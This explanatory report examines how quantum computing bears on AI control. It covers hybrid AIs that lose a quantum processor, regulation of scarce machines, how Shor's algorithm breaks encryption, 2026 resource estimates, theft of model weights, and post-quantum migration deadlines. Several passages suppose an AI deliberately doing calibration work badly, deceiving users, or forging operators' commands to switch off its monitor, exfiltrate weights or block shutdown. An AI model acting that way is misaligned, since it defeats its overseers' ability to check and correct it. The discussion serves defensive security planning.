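Automation could even make people more dependent on AI. If a laboratory's staff no longer knew how to tune their processor, they would need the AI to keep it working. An AI that deliberately did the job badly could be hard to catch. Operators could protect themselves by keeping a simpler calibration program they understood, even if it gave slightly worse results.

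### Losing the quantum processor

If operators disconnected a hybrid AI's quantum processor, the AI would keep everything that ran on ordinary chips, including its language, its memory and its ability to plan and write code. What it lost would depend on how it had used the processor.

Suppose developers trained a classical network on the properties of thousands of molecules that a quantum computer had calculated. The network would keep what it had learned even without further access to the quantum computer. But an AI that used the quantum computer for factoring, or for another of the few problems that a trained model can't solve in its place, would lose that ability as soon as it lost access.

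Cutting off access to the quantum processor could therefore end a research project that needed new simulations, but it would do little to stop an AI from deceiving its users or breaking into other computers, since neither activity needs a quantum processor. The argument that scarce hardware would keep an AI obedient applies only to an AI that can't function without that hardware, and with the algorithms known today, developers have no practical reason to build one.

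### Who gains when there are few machines

The scarcity of quantum hardware gives regulators some advantages. Inspectors can visit a few dozen sites more easily than thousands, and a government could require each site to have a licence and keep records of the programs it runs. In September 2024, the United States introduced export controls on quantum computers above a certain size and accuracy, and on powerful refrigerators of the kind used to cool superconducting chips. Such controls are easier to enforce when only a few companies make the equipment.

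But the owners have more direct control, because they decide who gets time on a machine and can give their own AI researchers priority. A regulator has influence only if the law lets it see the records and order a shutdown, and if it employs people who understand those records. Governments also have an interest in quantum computers. The US Department of Energy is offering companies money to build better ones, and a government that relied on such a machine might be reluctant to restrict it.

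Owners might not know what their machines were doing, either. Cryptographers have known since 2009 how a customer with a very simple quantum device could run a program on someone else's quantum computer without revealing the program or the data, a technique called blind quantum computing. A provider could still turn a customer away, but it couldn't tell a harmless program from a dangerous one. A regulator could ban hidden programs, but honest companies would then have to trust the provider with their trade secrets.

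Even complete control of the quantum computers would cover only a small part of what an AI does. A regulator who wanted to know how developers had trained an AI, or what the system was planning, would have to look at the ordinary chips.

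## What broken encryption would mean for the security of AI systems

A large quantum computer could affect who controls an AI even if the AI never used it and became no smarter. The computer's owner could break the encryption that data centres use to keep files private and to verify who is giving commands. Code-breaking is also the best-established use for such a machine. Shor's algorithm is enormously faster than any known classical method, and it avoids the difficulty of moving data in and out that limits most quantum proposals for AI. The input is a public key of a few hundred or a few thousand bits, so very little data has to be loaded. The output is a secret key of similar length, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly.

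### How Shor's algorithm finds a secret key

Public-key cryptography gives each user two linked keys. Anyone may know the public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to the owner or check the owner's digital signature. Only the owner has the private key, which decrypts the messages and produces the signatures. The private key can in principle be calculated from the public one, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to do it.

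In RSA, one common system, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating sequence. To factor 21, for example, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. This gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the sequence starts again, so its period is six. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8. Because 8² leaves a remainder of 1, the number 8² − 1 = 7 × 9 must be a multiple of 21. The number 7 is one factor of 21, and 9 shares the other factor, 3, with it. (Some starting numbers fail, and the computer then tries another.)

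For a 2,048-bit number, the period can be more than 600 digits long, so no classical computer could step through the sequence. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of powers. It then applies gates that make the amplitudes cancel for outcomes that don't fit the period. A measurement gives a number, and an ordinary computer can usually work out the period from it after a few attempts.

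Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve, with a rule for adding them. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q*, the sum of *k* copies of a fixed point *P*. Because *Q* equals *k* copies of *P*, the sum of *a* copies of *P* and *b* copies of *Q* stays the same when *b* goes up by 1 and *a* goes down by *k*. Shor's algorithm finds this repeating pattern, which reveals *k*.

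Symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one secret key, has no known pattern of this kind. An attacker can use Grover's algorithm to search the possible keys, but this at most halves the effective key length. Searching the 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ rounds. At one microsecond per round, that is about 460,000 years, or about 4,600 years if 10,000 quantum computers shared the work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't plan to replace symmetric encryption. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST believes its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its post-quantum security levels.

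Symmetric encryption still has an indirect weakness, because two computers that have never been in contact normally use a public-key method to agree on their shared key. Someone who records the whole exchange and later breaks the public-key step can read everything encrypted with that key.

### The 2026 estimates

In March 2026, two teams sharply lowered the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break encryption. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) designed two circuits at Google that find a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out how to run such circuits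 on neutral atoms. They work at the start-up Oratomic, and several also work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

| Key | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | About 9,700 | About 2.5 years |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | About 12,000 | 264 days |
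| 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| 2,048-bit RSA | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |

The figure of 2.5 years is Cain and colleagues' time per gate multiplied by 90 million gates. A machine with their headline number of 10,000 qubits would therefore run for years to find one key. For 26,000 qubits, they write "just a few days" in the abstract but 10 days in the main text.

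The two estimates aren't independent, because Cain and colleagues took their gate and qubit counts for elliptic curves from the Google paper by Babbush and colleagues. Google kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size for adding points on the curve, the most computationally demanding step, and that the circuit passed a test on 9,000 random inputs. It doesn't cover the number of physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about the hardware, such as an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds.

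Neither machine exists. The computer IBM plans for 2029 would have too few logical qubits to run Google's circuits, but the one it plans for 2033 would probably be large enough.

Jeff Thompson, a Princeton professor who runs a competing neutral-atom company, objects that many of Oratomic's assumptions are "untested". He told Ostrovsky (2026), in the April TIME article *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, that it is very easy to reduce the computer's estimated size by assuming better qubits. Ostrovsky also reports that Oratomic's paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

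Cain and colleagues' own account supports much of this objection. They assume that one round of error checks takes 1 millisecond, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms, but have run accurate two-qubit gates only in regions of a few hundred atoms. The 10-day figure also assumes that the machine can run 130 Toffoli gates at once, using a technique that researchers have simulated in detail for only about ten simultaneous operations.

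But most of the saving comes from more efficient error-correcting codes, not from assuming better qubits. Cain and colleagues use codes that store about three logical qubits in ten physical ones, while the surface code can need hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one. These codes need connections between distant qubits, which neutral-atom machines can provide by moving the atoms. If each round took 5 milliseconds, the computation would take 50 days instead of 10, which would still be fast enough for many attacks.

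### The part AI played

AI helped produce the Oratomic estimate, although Cain and colleagues don't mention this in their paper. Robert Huang, a coauthor, told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms were at first about 1,000 times worse. He then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool in which language models such as Gemini and Claude propose changes to a program and the best versions go on to the next round. The models tried thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way that was new to him. Huang thinks that without them the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up.

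The researchers then spent months checking the result. John Preskill, another author, said that people still drove the work by asking the right questions and guiding the AI towards useful answers. This account comes from the researchers themselves, who plan a separate paper on their use of AI. If they are right, AI's clearest contribution to a quantum threat so far is to have reduced the resources the attack would need, though no one has yet built a machine that could carry it out.

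### Stolen model weights

The White House budget office (OMB) warns in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a powerful enough quantum computer could decrypt much of today's protected data and defeat existing identity checks. The implications for AI in particular are an inference from how data centres generally use cryptography.

An AI developer's most valuable file is usually its trained model weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Encryption protects the weights when the developer copies them between data centres. An attacker could record that traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, an attack that security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later".

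The delay removes most of the benefit of stealing model weights. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a model whose encrypted weights were recorded in late 2026 and decrypted four years later would compete with models trained on roughly 250 to 600 times as much compute. Freely available models might well have overtaken it too. The theft would matter more if the old model had a dangerous skill that developers had since learned to withhold, such as helping to make a biological weapon, because that skill would still be dangerous after better models appeared.

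Other recordings could stay valuable for longer. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives medical records and government secrets as examples of data that must stay confidential for many years. People discuss their health with chatbots, and governments use AI for sensitive work, so a developer's customers may have more to lose from old recordings than the developer.

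The speed of the machine limits this kind of attack. Modern connections normally use a new key each time, and the attacker has to break each key separately. A computer that takes 10 days per key could open about 36 recordings a year. One that runs at Google's estimated speed could open more than 20,000, so the attacker would still have to choose which recordings to open, but much less carefully.

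### Forged updates and commands

A digital signature lets a computer check that a file came from its supposed sender and that nobody has changed it. The sender uses the private key to calculate the signature from the file's contents, and the receiver checks it with the public key. Babbush and colleagues list some uses of elliptic-curve signatures: authenticating software and firmware updates, confirming that a computer is starting the right operating system, and protecting the connections through which administrators control cloud servers. AI companies use the same kinds of server.

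An attacker who found a software supplier's private key could sign anything in that supplier's name. Eugenia Lostri, a security policy analyst at Google, warns in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* that forged signatures could make malicious software look like a legitimate update. By inference, such an update in an AI data centre could switch off the program that monitors a model, remove the model's restrictions or send its weights elsewhere. A forged administrator's login could start copies of the model or block an order to shut it down.

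Unlike the theft of old weights, signature forgery would matter from the first day a capable quantum computer existed, and a slow one would be enough. Companies often keep the same signing key for years, so an attacker could spend 264 days finding it and then sign any number of files with it. Operators might not notice, because the forged signatures would pass every check.

Repairs would also be difficult by then. An operator replacing the old signature method remotely would have to send an update, which the receiving computers would check with that same method. An attacker could send a competing update that also passed the check. Operators therefore have to replace the method before anyone has a quantum computer that can break it, or visit the computers in person afterwards.

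An attacker with a forged signature still needs a way to deliver the file, and a careful operator may compare the update with a copy obtained another way or require several people to approve it. People at the site could also cut the power. An AI trying to forge its operators' commands would also need access to a code-breaking quantum computer. Today, it is easier for an AI or a human thief to use stolen passwords or ordinary software flaws.

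### Post-quantum cryptography

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's algorithm isn't known to solve. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on a version of learning with errors, the problem behind the protocol for checking quantum computations, and SLH-DSA depends on scrambling functions. Tim Hudson, president of the OpenSSL Corporation, notes in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, supports all three.

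Nobody has proved that these problems are hard for quantum computers, so NIST is preparing alternatives. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*, NIST chose a method called HQC in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and is still evaluating nine more signature methods. Organisations can also combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

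The new signatures are larger. A signature made with the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common form of RSA (Regenscheid, 2026). The extra size could cause problems for satellite navigation or messages between cars, but it would make no noticeable difference to a 200-gigabyte file of model weights.

Replacing the old methods everywhere is the slow part. In June, the White House set deadlines for this in an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan, which supports those deadlines. In March, Google had announced an earlier deadline of its own.

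| Deadline | Who or what it covers | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | Google | Complete its own migration |
| End of 2030 | The US government's most important civilian systems | Use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| End of 2031 | The same systems | Use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2030 | NIST standards | Old public-key methods allowed only at the user's own risk |
| After 2035 | NIST standards | Old public-key methods banned |

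The US government prioritizes keys over signatures, which protects against recording. Google agrees in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* that recording is today's threat, but it has decided to prioritize authentication. Cloudflare, which runs security services for much of the internet and has also moved its deadline to 2029, takes this as a sign that Google is worried about a code-breaking machine as early as 2030. Google's order makes more sense for AI systems, because forged commands would do more damage than the theft of an outdated model.

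These dates are ambitious. NIST says earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. MeriTalk reports that government auditors examined 24 US agencies and found that none had fully carried out three preparations: listing vulnerable systems, estimating costs and testing the new methods.

Google is also a leading AI developer, but its announcement covers the whole company and doesn't mention Gemini or model weights. It says Chrome already supports post-quantum cryptography and Android 17 will include ML-DSA signatures. Developers that rent computers from a cloud company depend partly on that company's schedule, though Lostri says customers will also have work to do. The June order also tells officials to propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. That rule could apply to AI developers that sell to the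 US government.

AI companies are buying hardware that may still be in use after these deadlines. NIST warns that some devices can't change how they check software signatures once they leave the factory. A server like this, bought in 2027 and still running in 2031, would need post-quantum signature checks from the start.
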